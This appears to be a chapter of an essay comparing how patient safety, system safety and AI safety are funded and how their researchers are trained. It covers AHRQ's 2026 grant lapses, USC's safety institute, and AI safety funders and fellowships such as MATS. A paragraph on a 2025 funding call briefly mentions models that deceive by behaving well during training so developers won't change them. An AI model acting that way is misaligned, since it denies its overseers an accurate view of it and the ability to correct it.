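On 15 July 2026, AHRQ told 150 grantees by letter that it would not continue their awards. The agency usually approves a project for several years but releases the money one year at a time, after checking progress. These grantees had never received the next year's money, and the letters came a median of 349 days after their funding stopped. Cope, who is chief science officer of AcademyHealth, an association of health services researchers, traced the awards to 78 institutions in 33 states and found about $94 million in unspent funds. At least 50 more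 awards had lapsed without a letter.

The losses were heaviest among awards that train researchers. The 150 included all 20 of the affected programme's institutional training grants, which pay for groups of doctoral students and recent graduates at a university, and all 16 centres that taught researchers to work inside health systems. Only two of the 36 awards that AHRQ continued were for training, careers or centres. Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* reported that Emory University kept supporting its current trainees but could not accept new ones. A training programme that misses several intakes leaves a gap in the field's workforce for years, whereas a research project that loses its grant may find another sponsor and restart.

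The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees AHRQ, gave several reasons. In April a spokesman blamed the slow release of money on a government shutdown and the late passage of the spending bill. He also said the agency was turning towards the priorities of the president and the health secretary, and would hire staff and award new grants. In its 2027 budget request, the department proposed cutting AHRQ's funding by a third and called much of its research wasteful or a duplicate of work at the National Institutes of Health. Most of the July letters listed current priorities, including patient safety, antibiotic resistance, artificial intelligence, nutrition and autism. The 16 centres were told instead that the agency had cancelled their programme and so had no funds for it. The department maintained that it had not terminated the grants but had declined to continue them, which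 AHRQ's director may do by law.

The stated priorities don't explain which grants ended, though a new administration may change a research agenda and some overlap with the much larger National Institutes of Health is plausible. Cope compared those priorities with the titles and public health statements of the 134 awards whose letters cited them, and found that at least 52 were on a listed subject, including 21 on patient safety. One was a trial in 40 hospitals of ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotics when patients go home. AHRQ let it lapse and, in the same period, restored funding for a very similar study. AcademyHealth represents the researchers who lost funding, but Cope's comparison uses public records that others can check.

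The claim of duplication also conflicts with the Institute of Medicine's reasons for not placing patient safety at the National Institutes of Health. To support this claim, the 2027 request would need evidence that the institutes now routinely study systems of care.

In court the government argued that Congress had given AHRQ a lump sum, which the agency could use for any purpose within its mission. On 7 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that a lump sum lets an agency choose among uses but not withhold the money altogether. In that decision, *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, GAO found that the department had broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 by holding back fiscal 2025 funds after it dismissed the grants staff. The decision did not restart the grants. By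 then Roll Call had reported that $80 million of the fiscal 2025 money had gone back to the Treasury, and a federal court had ordered AHRQ to keep $70 million available while a lawsuit by two medical societies continued.

It is still partly unknown where AHRQ's money is going. In September 2026, senators asked about agreements that had moved AHRQ funds to other agencies, according to AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Funding Questions, Preventive Care, and the Evidence Needed* (2026). *Proposed AHRQ Cut Raises Questions About Infection Prevention Research and Support* (Martonicz, 2026) reported a proposal the same month to cut the agency's funding by $27.7 million. In late October, AcademyHealth still could not tell how much of the appropriation was reaching health services research (*Unanswered Questions Remain About AHRQ Funding and Grantmaking*, 2026).

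### Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety gets most of its outside research money from philanthropy, above all from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In a 2023 overview of AI safety funding, Stephen McAleese estimated that Coefficient Giving spent about $46 million on the field that year. That is close to AHRQ's $50 million in 2001, but only a little over half as much after adjusting for inflation. In December 2024, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety.

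Coefficient Giving makes many grants to organisations that approach it or that its staff seek out, and it also issues targeted calls for proposals. In February 2025 it opened a call for technical research with about $40 million to spend over five months, with more available if the proposals were good enough. A first application needed only 300 words. Grants could cover anything from credits for using commercial models to the costs of starting a new research organisation.

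The call listed 21 topics. Several dealt with models that deceive, for example by behaving well in training so that developers won't change them. Others covered attacks that get past a model's safeguards, and interpretability, or working out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. Two topics were mainly mathematical, and the last two invited conceptual work and ambitious new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people.

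AHRQ had taken its questions from a public meeting of people who ran, bought and used health care. Coefficient Giving's staff wrote their list from their own knowledge of the research, which probably made the topics more precise but also let a small group of specialists decide which problems would be easiest to get funded. The list had nothing like AHRQ's call for research on working conditions, so a researcher who wanted to study how deadlines, staffing or management in AI companies affect safety would have had to look elsewhere for funding, perhaps to the funder's separate grants for policy work.

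Governments are the next large source of money. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Much of that pays its own staff to test models, so its research largely addresses the government's questions about what the newest systems can do. It also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million from partners including the Canadian government, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. The fund invited applications from researchers in complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science as well as machine learning. Like AHRQ's developing centres, it tried to bring in people with useful skills but no record in the field. Another British agency, the Advanced Research and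 Invention Agency, committed £59 million to a programme on mathematical guarantees of safety.

American public funding has been smaller. In 2023 the National Science Foundation gave $10.9 million to 11 university projects on the safety of systems that learn from data. The field's main private donor, Open Philanthropy, helped pay for the programme, as did Good Ventures. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

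AI companies probably spend more on safety research than any outside funder, but they don't publish comparable budgets. Their researchers can study the newest models before anyone else, and the companies can change the research agenda at short notice. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning systems smarter than humans and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received the promised share. The team had also invited outside researchers to work on the same problems, such as how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, through a $10 million grant programme run with help from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive.

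The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, most of it related to AI. It asks several advisers to value each application independently and uses software to combine their judgements, so a proposal has more than one route to approval. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 to health and to what it calls AI resilience. It did not say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. Even 1% of that for safety research would be several times what Coefficient Giving spent in 2023, and a donor of that size could change the field's agenda by itself.

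### The loss of FTX, and depending on one funder

AI safety has already lost one major donor. In February 2022 the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to projects on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. Unusually, it gave more than 100 people their own budgets to award as they saw fit, so that no single committee would choose every project.

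FTX ran out of customers' money in November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that the fund would probably never pay many of the grants it had promised. Researchers who had left jobs or hired staff because of those promises had to find other money within weeks. Those who had already been paid could lose the money too, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover earlier gifts for its creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to align future systems, decided to return $1.25 million. The FTX estate later went to court for records of $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit.

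The Future Fund had divided its funding decisions among more than 100 people, but all their budgets came from the same company and failed at the same time. Having several sources of money therefore protects a field better than having many people advise a single source.

Open Philanthropy kept the field going after the loss of another funder, and offered help to some of that funder's stranded grantees. But it expected many more requests for the same money, so it paused most of its new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out how much more selective it needed to be. The pause ended in January 2023, with a higher standard for grants.

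Depending on a healthy donor has milder effects that are harder to see. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Its owners were entitled to do that, but researchers in those areas, who had done nothing wrong, had few other places to apply. A young researcher who sees this has a good reason to choose a topic the main funder supports.

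System safety depended on one customer, the Department of Defense, which rarely stopped buying weapons, but individual projects could leave safety work out of their budgets, as happened in the Navy. Patient safety in the United States depended on an agency with a permanent place in law and support from Congress, and for two decades that looked like the most secure arrangement of the three. Patient safety researchers in other countries are less exposed to changes at that agency. England's National Institute for Health and Care Research put £25 million into six patient safety research centres from 2023.

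The law gives AHRQ's grantees an advantage over those of a failed donor. They can point to an appropriation, two medical societies could sue, and an auditor could find that the government had acted illegally. But none of this had restored most of the grants by late October 2026, more than a year after payments began to stop. Few laboratories can pay their staff for that long while they wait for a judgment.

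More public funding would therefore help AI safety mainly by adding a source whose money doesn't depend on the same fortunes. It would be a mistake to let a government agency become the new sole funder. Pooled funds such as the Alignment Project look more promising, because the loss of one contributor need not end the programme. But some contributors, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, are AI developers, so the people who choose the projects need to be free to fund research whose results might be inconvenient for those companies.

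## Courses, degrees and fellowships

AHRQ had money for more centres of excellence than there were experienced teams to run them. Training is the usual remedy for such a shortage, but different kinds prepare people for different work. A short course equips someone who already has a job, such as an engineer who has just become the safety officer on a missile programme. A degree is a credential that other employers recognise. A research fellowship pays a newcomer to carry out a project under an experienced researcher, so that the newcomer can manage the next one with less help. A few weeks of safety teaching within a medical or engineering degree give students the basic knowledge to notice a hazard and know whom to tell.

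Only supervised research, in a fellowship or a doctorate, directly trains new researchers. System safety put most of its effort into short courses and degrees for practitioners. Patient safety added safety teaching to the existing training for doctors and nurses. AI safety has mostly trained researchers.

### The USC institute, 1952 to 1997

After the Second World War, US Air Force commanders at Norton Air Force Base in San Bernardino, California, wanted a place where officers could learn to prevent crashes and investigate them scientifically. They chose the University of Southern California (USC), which had already done aeronautical research for the military and was in the middle of the aircraft industry. The first class began on 1 September 1952. According to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, the students were flying squadron officers, and their teachers came from engineering,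 psychology, management and communications.

The programme grew into the Institute of Safety and Systems Management, which offered degrees from bachelor's to doctorate. In 1963 it introduced a master's degree for American military personnel serving in Europe, and it eventually taught at about 70 US bases around the world. Federal fellowships in occupational safety paid for many of its graduate students, and the armed services and aerospace companies paid for others. Charles Bolden, an astronaut who later ran NASA, took its master's in systems management in 1977.

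By 1987 that master's degree had 1,800 off-campus students at 56 sites and earned USC about $2 million a year, yet the university agreed to hand it to the University of Denver in return for a share of the revenue for five years. In the Los Angeles Times' *USC May Deal Major Program to U of Denver* (1987), officials said they did not want an off-campus programme larger than its academic base in Los Angeles, and worried about controlling quality when so many professors taught so far away. Hal Hendrick, the institute's interim director, added that large extension programmes "have a history of being associated with institutions of lesser quality". About 30 teachers were to move to Denver's payroll, leaving about 35 at the institute.

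The institute closed in 1997, though some accounts say 1992. USC's *Institute of Safety and Systems Management*, an entry in the May 1995 catalogue, has a full list of staff and five degrees on offer. The next year's catalogue leaves the institute out of its list of schools. But the university had given students two years' notice, and the *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) of Mansour Rahimi, an associate professor at the institute, shows him in that post until 1997. USC probably stopped admitting students around 1996 and closed the institute when the last of them had finished.

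The closure followed a strategic study of the whole university, which found that the institute no longer fitted USC's plans. Hendrick's worry about reputation may help explain why. Money may also have mattered, since Denver's payments were due to end around 1992 and aerospace companies in Southern California were cutting jobs after the Cold War, but that is a guess from the timing.

The 1995 staff list has six full professors, 11 associate professors and no assistant professors, so USC had apparently stopped hiring young academics for the institute. The institute's only doctorate was in human factors, and none of its degrees had system safety in the title. Students took system safety as a course within a broader safety degree. A doctoral student in human factors could still write a thesis on hazards, but the institute, the best-known academic home of system safety, was not set up to produce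 researchers in the subject even before it closed.

*Professor James Moore Celebrates 30 Years at USC* (Nie, 2018) reports that USC told several tenured members of the institute that they would lose their jobs. Moore, a transport researcher in another small school at USC, responded by moving his main appointment to civil engineering in 1998.

Rahimi joined USC's department of industrial and systems engineering. At the institute he had taught system safety and studied industrial robots, including how to check their software for hazards. His later courses covered project management, human factors and the environmental effects of technology, but not system safety, and most of his later papers were about transport and the environment. He still worked on a few safety projects, such as a study of accidents at railway crossings. According to Fullerton and Cypress Colleges' *Dr. Najmedin Meshkati*,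 his colleague Najmedin Meshkati also moved to engineering and directed the school's continuing education, which included the aviation safety courses. Two people are too few to represent a faculty of 17, but Rahimi's career is what one would expect when a researcher joins a department with other priorities.

USC's short courses outlasted its degrees. The USC Aviation Safety and Security Program has trained more than 10,000 people since 1952 and has over 60 instructors with practical experience in their subjects. Its *System Safety Certificate* (2017), for engineers and project managers, has core courses in system safety, software safety and human error, and an elective on the safety of AI systems. Such courses can continue as long as employers find them worth the fees, and USC needs few tenured professors to teach them. But they don't prepare people to supervise doctorates.

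### Training for regulators

Another kind of safety degree had the support of a federal agency, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). NIOSH resulted from a 1970 workplace safety law and had a duty to give the country a steady supply of qualified staff. It asked a professor at Auburn University in Alabama to develop an undergraduate programme, and he and a colleague applied for a grant to cover the teaching and a stipend to attract students. The agency later favoured graduate training, and in 1982 Auburn joined a regional centre with a school of public health. It still applies to renew its funding every five years.

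USC belonged to the same scheme. Rahimi directed two NIOSH training grants from 1994 to 1997, worth a total of $428,000, but they did not save the institute. Federal money can start a degree and fill its classes, but the university decides whether to keep the degree.

In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a short course called System Safety and Reliability Analysis because its staff needed to be able to read fault trees after that year's Reactor Safety Study. The teachers were David Haasl, a consultant who had worked on fault trees at Boeing in the 1960s, Norman Roberts of the University of Washington, and the commission's own analysts. By the time the course text, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), came out, more than 200 staff and contractors had taken the course, roughly 40 a year.

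The NRC also wanted the handbook to make available "otherwise undocumented material" on how to build and evaluate fault trees. Engineers had used fault trees for almost two decades, and some of what they knew had passed from person to person without being published. A course for practitioners therefore made a lasting addition to the literature. The NRC later offered a series of courses in probabilistic risk assessment, with instructors from private industry and the national laboratories.

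The course gave the commission people able to judge contractors' work, which the Navy's safety programme had lacked. AI regulators will need similar training for staff who read developers' risk assessments, and training a few dozen people a year might be enough to make a difference.

### A safety course for every engineer

Engineers who will never work for a regulator or hold a safety post make most design decisions. Pendley and Saleh (2011) argued in *System Safety Literacy and Multidisciplinary Engineering Education* that they should all take a one-semester course on how accidents happen, in their final undergraduate year or first year of graduate study. Saleh, an aerospace engineer, had taught such a course at the Georgia Institute of Technology for several years.

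Pendley and Saleh's case depends on accidents in different industries having much in common. A design flaw combines with mistakes in operation, poor management or weak regulation, often long after the flaw appeared. If that is so, chemical and aerospace engineers can learn from the same examples. The existing advanced safety courses were optional, and each covered a single industry. Pendley and Saleh also hoped that graduates would remember old accidents after their employers had forgotten them, and would think about how a new design might fail while they could still change it.

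The Georgia course began with case studies, among them the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses. The next four hours covered defence in depth, the principle of putting several different barriers between a hazard and an accident so that safety never depends on just one. Another six to eight hours covered risk analysis, including fault trees. Students wrote a two-page critique of each reading and a longer paper on a subject of their choice.

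The engineering curriculum was already crowded, so Pendley and Saleh asked for only one semester. As a result, they had to omit or barely cover several subjects they considered important, such as human error and the role of software in accidents. They also matched each part of the course to outcomes that ABET, the accreditor of American engineering degrees, expects students to reach by graduation. A department could then use the course to meet requirements it already had, but ABET did not require this course, and others could meet the same requirements.

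Students rated the course highly in anonymous surveys. Some wanted more mathematics, and some thought there were too many case studies while others thought there were too few. The course had not run long enough to assess its long-term effect, which would be hard to measure anyway because serious accidents are rare and graduates go to many different employers. The argument for literacy is plausible where a designer fails to see a hazard. It is weaker where people know about a hazard and accept it because of cost or a deadline, and the managers who make those decisions may never have studied engineering.

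### Teaching safety to people who already have a profession

AHRQ and the Department of Veterans Affairs set up the Patient Safety Improvement Corps in 2003 to train working staff. AHRQ intended it for state employees who handled reports of harm to patients, and for hospital partners the states selected. According to RAND's *Evaluation of the Patient Safety Improvement Corps* (2006), trainees attended three one-week sessions, did homework between them and completed a team project. The plan was to train teams from all 50 states in three years.

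A year after three weeks of training, about half of the state agency representatives from the first two groups said they had started or changed legislation. These results were self-reported, and many of the trainees already had jobs in which they could influence state rules. AIR's *AHRQ Patient Safety Improvement Corps (PSIC) Training Program Evaluation* later surveyed participants and the leaders of their organisations, visited six states, and found evidence that the training had spread. Both evaluations looked at how people used their new skills, not whether they stayed in safety work.

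Veterans Affairs, which runs the largest hospital system in the United States, also trains fewer people for longer. It has offered a two-year fellowship in health care quality since the late 1990s and later added a one-year fellowship in patient safety. Both pay clinicians to work on improvement projects and research, and they have become more important since AHRQ stopped funding its own training awards. These fellowships are the closest thing in patient safety to AI safety fellowships, but a nurse or doctor who finishes one and can't find a safety job can go back to treating patients.

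Universities including Northwestern, Johns Hopkins and Imperial College London have offered master's degrees in patient safety, sometimes combined with health care quality. The degrees suit clinicians and managers who want a credential for a senior safety post but may not want to become researchers.

The World Health Organization dealt with the crowded curriculum differently from Pendley and Saleh. It published a curriculum guide for medical schools in 2009 and an edition in 2011 that also served dentists, midwives, nurses and pharmacists. The guide has 11 topics, from human factors to medication safety, and a school can fit them into existing courses instead of finding room for a new one. The drawback is that safety may then have no dedicated teacher, and a busy lecturer can drop it without anyone noticing.

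American doctors study patient safety again after medical school. They train for several years as supervised hospital residents, and some then become fellows, which in medicine means trainees in a subspecialty such as cardiology. The council that accredits these programmes requires training in safety and quality improvement. *Expanding Training in Quality Improvement and Patient Safety* (Neumeier, Levy and colleagues, 2020) examined this training for fellows at the University of Colorado. Although 90% of fellows thought improvement work was important, only half had systematically analysed their own practice. Three-quarters of programme directors were interested in a formal curriculum, but only a quarter could name anyone to help teach it.

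Colorado responded by pooling its few experts. They taught fellows from all specialties together in three seminars totaling 12 hours. Each fellow brought a case in which a patient was harmed, worked out its causes, planned a project to prevent a repeat and learned how to publish the results. Between 2017 and 2019, 106 people attended the first seminar and just under 50 attended each of the others. They came from 44 specialties.

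Nine in ten of those who filled in an evaluation gave the highest satisfaction rating, and knowledge scores rose in most areas. But the university tested people immediately after each seminar, so it could not tell how much they would remember. There was some reason to doubt they would remember it, because most of the fellows had studied safety before, in medical school or as residents, and still did poorly on the questions they answered before the seminars. Fellows also could not find mentors for some of their projects, and faculty asked to sit in on the seminars to learn the material themselves. Colorado then had to start a separate series to train faculty.

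### Fellowships in AI safety

MATS, the best-known fellowship in AI safety, began as a part-time project by Stanford students. It matches newcomers with established researchers, who supervise them on a project for about three months. According to an advertisement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it has had 446 fellows over four years. The summer programme ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. Each fellow received $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. Fellows pay nothing, so funders must cover at least $27,000 for each of them, plus housing, meals, travel and staff.

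About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, according to an internal analysis by MATS, and about 120, or one in 18, received offers. MATS used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short and to help score the rest. Individual mentors then ranked those who reached the last stage.

MATS is also growing quickly. The *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, from 28 September to 4 December, was its first autumn intake and part of a move to three intakes a year. With 120 people in each, MATS would train 360 people a year, nearly as many as in its first four years combined.

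Other programmes prepare people for a fellowship or a first job. ARENA teaches the programming and machine learning skills needed for safety research. It usually takes about 30 people at a time for four or five weeks in London, and pays for their travel and accommodation. BlueDot Impact, which has a team of only seven, runs short online courses with small-group discussions. It has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, according to 80,000 Hours, so its courses are closer to the teaching of safety literacy in medicine than to research training.

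AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's, for example, lasts four months and has offered $3,850 a week plus money for computing. The company reported that over 40% of its first group later joined full time. That is a high rate, but Anthropic had chosen people it might want to hire, and a company fellowship also lets the employer assess candidates over several months.

Doctorates take far longer. In Britain, King's College London and Imperial College have run a doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI since 2019, and the University of York opened one in 2024 on the safety of autonomous systems, with funding for about 60 students. A British doctorate of this kind takes four years, so York's first students should graduate in about 2028. York had already taught safety engineering for decades, so its centre is one of the few places where AI researchers are likely to learn hazard analysis as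 a routine part of their training. Harvard, Stanford and other American universities have taught courses in AI safety, usually as electives for computer science students.

### Who gets a job, and who answers the survey

According to the MATS advertisement, about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have helped found a start-up in the field. An earlier report on a single group, the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, is more informative. It covers people who stayed on for further research after the main programme. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety. But 33% were doing independent research, which often depends on short grants, and only 6% had jobs at specialist technical safety organisations. Another 22% were taking a doctorate and 17% had not yet found employment.

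Alumni surveys can mislead because people with good news are more likely to reply. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) used a survey that only 46% of alumni from the first four programmes answered. Suppose 80% of respondents to a survey with that response rate were working in the field. The true share for all alumni could be as low as 37%, if none of the others were, or as high as 91%, if all of them were. The real figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but it can't be determined from the survey alone.

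The newer MATS survey, from 2025, had 123 replies, and MATS warns that they lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. In the latest cohort, 94% appear under AI safety organisations and 100% under leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap almost completely or the responses were miscoded. The written summary also gives a lower range for safety organisations than the table does. These employment shares are too doubtful to rely on.

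Alumni who join an AI company may also work on something other than safety. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three who said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Two were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities, though one of them also described the job as alignment.

Even with a perfect response rate, selection would remain the harder problem. MATS accepts about 5% of applicants and looks for research skill, so many of those it picks would probably have found work in the field anyway. For example, before joining MATS, Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, had earned a master's degree in machine learning, started a doctorate and done safety research on a grant, according to Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving. MATS may well have given him the idea and the contacts for Apollo,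 but he was already a researcher.

The same question applies to BlueDot on a larger scale. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students have full-time jobs in AI safety, but its own count for the entire field in 2025 was only about 1,100. The field has grown since then, and BlueDot probably counts a wider range of jobs, but some of those students must also have been in the field, or well on the way to it, when they took the course. To allow for this, 80,000 Hours assumes, purely for illustration, that the course made each person about 10% more likely to join, which would still amount to nearly 100 careers.

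Alumni's accounts of their careers give some idea of how fellowships help. In the 2025 survey, 32 credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, but most answers concerned reputation and contacts, which matter a great deal in a small field without a standard qualification. Bergal also breaks down Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of career influences. Of 329 people, a quarter named a university student group among their top four influences. Only 2% named MATS, which was then less than two years old, and another 2% named BlueDot's online course.

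Programmes could learn more about their effect by tracking the applicants they narrowly reject. A mentor at MATS ranks applicants and makes offers from the top of the list, so the last person admitted and the first person left on the waiting list should be fairly similar. If MATS traced people on both sides of the cut-off two years later, the difference in their careers would be a much better guide to its effect than a survey of alumni. Each mentor has only a few applicants near the cut-off, so a reliable answer would take several cohorts. The hospitals and universities that teach patient safety could do the same for any oversubscribed fellowship.

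### Too many researchers?

People in AI safety often complain that its training favours researchers over everyone else the field needs. For 2026, Kairos and Constellation expect 2,000 research fellows and only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work, so research fellows make up 87% of the total. In the 2025 count of the field, technical researchers held about 55% of the jobs, and people in policy, governance and advocacy held the rest. The categories don't match exactly, since some research fellows study policy, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

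Employers report shortages that fit the complaint. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified ones for a job helping to run it. Most participants so far in Kairos's fellowship for student group organisers have gone into research instead. Experienced managers are scarce too, so senior researchers sometimes have to manage people. Bergal thinks many of the people research and policy organisations are now hiring would achieve more by starting or helping to lead a training programme.

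These sources have an interest in the matter. Kairos, Constellation and 80,000 Hours all recruit or train people for the field, and Bergal's team funds much of that work, with more than $150 million in grants in 2025. But the people who run training programmes are also best placed to see a shortage of staff for them. Research training can also lead to other careers. Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS with Christian Smith, was one of its first fellows and joined the organisers after sending them a list of suggested improvements. MATS now has tracks for policy, technical governance and computing infrastructure alongside its research on models and theory.

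Even so, the complaint is largely right, and comparison with the older fields shows a gap that its supporters rarely mention. The USC and NRC courses taught people to investigate accidents and check other people's analyses. Government staff have to read the safety frameworks and incident reports that AI companies must now produce, but few AI safety fellowships train people for that work. A four-week course for working engineers and officials, like the one the Air Force used for its new safety staff, would cost much less per person than a research fellowship and would not require anyone to change careers.

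### Who holds the permanent posts

The secure jobs in system safety were in industry and government, where contracts required the work. Academic posts were fewer and less secure, even for tenured professors at USC. Those who teach the subject at universities usually belong to a department in another field. Saleh, for instance, was an associate professor of aerospace engineering who also worked on satellites.

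Patient safety has many more people with permanent posts, but most are employed as clinicians. All six people who wrote up the Colorado seminars were on the staff of medical schools, in fields such as cardiology, lung disease and hospital medicine. Clinicians can keep their jobs if they lose a safety grant, but they have less time for research and teaching because treating patients comes first. This helps explain why Colorado had so few people who could teach its fellows.

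AI safety researchers, and many of the people who train them, more often depend on a company, a non-profit or a grant. The employers MATS names for its mentors include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and several non-profits, but no university. These mentors know the newest systems well, and their employers may hire the fellows afterwards. But a mentor at a company can supervise only for as long as the employer allows, whereas supervising students is part of a professor's job. If a few large employers withdrew their staff, MATS could be unable to offer most of its places even if it still had money and applicants.

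## Journals, conferences and what counts as a result

To win a permanent university post, a researcher needs publications that a hiring committee will accept as evidence of good work. Committee members often know little about the candidate's subject, so they rely on peer review, in which other specialists look for mistakes in a paper and advise a journal's editors whether to publish it. Reviewers miss many mistakes, but publication shows that somebody competent has checked the result. Peer review also sets a field's standards of evidence, because researchers see which studies are accepted and design their next ones to match. If a new field has no journal, its researchers have to satisfy the reviewers of an older journal, who may find their questions odd or their methods weak.

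The leading computer science conferences review full papers, reject most of them and publish the rest. Universities count these papers towards promotion much as medical schools count journal articles.

### A newsletter for working engineers

System safety's first periodical was a society newsletter, which Roger Lockwood launched in January 1964. The next year George Peters, of the rocket engine maker Rocketdyne, took over as editor and renamed it *Hazard Prevention*. The International System Safety Society dates the change to both June and August 1965 in its history, but August is more likely because the society ties it to a numbered issue.

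Lockwood and one interim editor were at USC, but most of the other early editors with a known employer came from industry or the military, including Boeing and Ford Aerospace. Don Layton edited *Hazard Prevention* from 1970 to 1977 at the Naval Postgraduate School, the military university where Banas wrote his thesis. The editors had trouble keeping to a schedule at first, and only a few issues appeared in the 15 months after Peters left at the end of 1966.

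The field's technical papers began at a system safety symposium in Seattle in June 1965, sponsored by the University of Washington and Boeing. Engineers gave the first papers on fault trees there, according to Ericson (2000), in *Fault Tree Analysis*. Boeing was already using the method on the whole Minuteman system, so the Air Force and its contractors had accepted fault trees well before any reviewer saw a paper about them. The symposium mainly introduced the method to other engineers and showed them how to use it.

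*Hazard Prevention* also printed speeches, including one that John Reed, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, gave in Denver in July 1973. The society has since reprinted it as Reed (2023), *Keynote Address Delivered to the 1st International System Safety Symposium*. Reed told members that transport accidents had killed 60,789 Americans in 1972, 55,358 of them on the roads. He urged them to apply their methods to railways, pipelines and highways, and reported that the federal agency for urban transit had hired a system safety staff on his board's advice. This was useful news for engineers looking for new contracts. But Reed offered little evidence that system safety had reduced accidents, beyond pointing to the airlines' low accident rate.

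In September 1999 the society renamed the periodical *Journal of System Safety*, to make both the society and the journal "much more professional". The editor at the time stayed until 2007, and his successors also came from companies. Renaming the journal could not by itself get universities to count its articles towards promotion.

Academics who studied accidents had other places to publish. The *Journal of Occupational Accidents*, founded in 1976, became *Safety Science* in 1991, and *Reliability Engineering*, founded in 1980, added "System Safety" to its title in 1988. *Safety Science* publishes work by psychologists and sociologists as well as engineers, while *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* focuses more on mathematical models of failure and risk. A professor could build a career on papers in these two journals without writing for *Hazard Prevention*. This probably made it harder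 to produce the research into better methods that contractors had asked Banas for, because the engineers who knew the problems and the academics who had time to study them were writing for different readers.

### Medical journals and the problem of the local project

Patient safety researchers could publish in journals that doctors already respected. *Quality in Health Care* began in 1992, became *Quality and Safety in Health Care* in 2002, and has been *BMJ Quality & Safety* since 2011. The *Journal of Patient Safety* followed in 2005. Many researchers also wrote for their own specialties. *The impact of "To Err Is Human" on patient safety in anesthesiology* (Neuhaus, Grawe and colleagues, 2022) found 1,036 anaesthesiology publications from 2000 to 2019 that cited the Institute of Medicine's report. An anaesthetist who wrote one of these papers could earn credit from colleagues who were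 not particularly interested in safety.

The randomised trial, medicine's preferred evidence, was often a poor fit for patient safety research. In these trials, researchers assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so that the groups differ only in the treatment. But a hospital that changes how nurses hand over patients at the end of a shift usually changes it for everyone, while staff and workloads are changing too. Smith and Valenta (2018) note in *Safety I to Safety II* that safety researchers often cannot run randomised trials and need other designs, including interviews and observation.

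*Quality and Safety in Health Care* responded by setting its own standards. *QIR and SQUIRE* (Thomson and Moss, 2008) explains that the journal had a special format for reports of local improvement projects. In 2005 it published draft guidelines, known as SQUIRE, for more scholarly studies of such projects. *SQUIRE arrives* (Stevens and Thomson, 2008) describes how editors and researchers revised the draft at a conference in Boston in 2007, then sent it to about 50 colleagues and put it through three rounds of review. The guidelines ask authors to describe the hospital, the change and how they studied its effects, so that readers can judge whether it might work elsewhere. Nurses and doctors could now publish what they had learned on their own wards if they reported it carefully.

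*Pediatric Quality and Safety*, a journal for improvement projects in children's care, has published this kind of paper since its first issue in September 2016. *A Letter to Our Reviewers* (Brilli, McClead and colleagues, 2025) reports that the journal had received 1,246 manuscripts and published 687 papers by early 2025. If those figures cover the same papers, the journal accepts more than half of what it receives, so hospital staff have a realistic chance of publishing there.

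AHRQ also paid for another kind of publication, a website of cases called WebM&M, which opened in February 2003. It was named after the "morbidity and mortality" meetings at which doctors discuss treatment that went wrong. Readers sent in real cases, and the editors, based at the University of California, San Francisco, asked experts to analyse them. Ranji and Wachter (2019), in *Patient Safety and the Evolution of WebM&M and PSNet*, report that teachers in several health professions use the cases in class. A companion site, PSNet, opened in 2005 and had collected summaries of more than 15,000 articles, books and other resources by 2019. Both men edited the sites and so had reason to praise them, but the design was sensible because it let a nurse contribute a case without running a study and let a student learn from it without searching dozens of journals.

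### The literature after *To Err Is Human*

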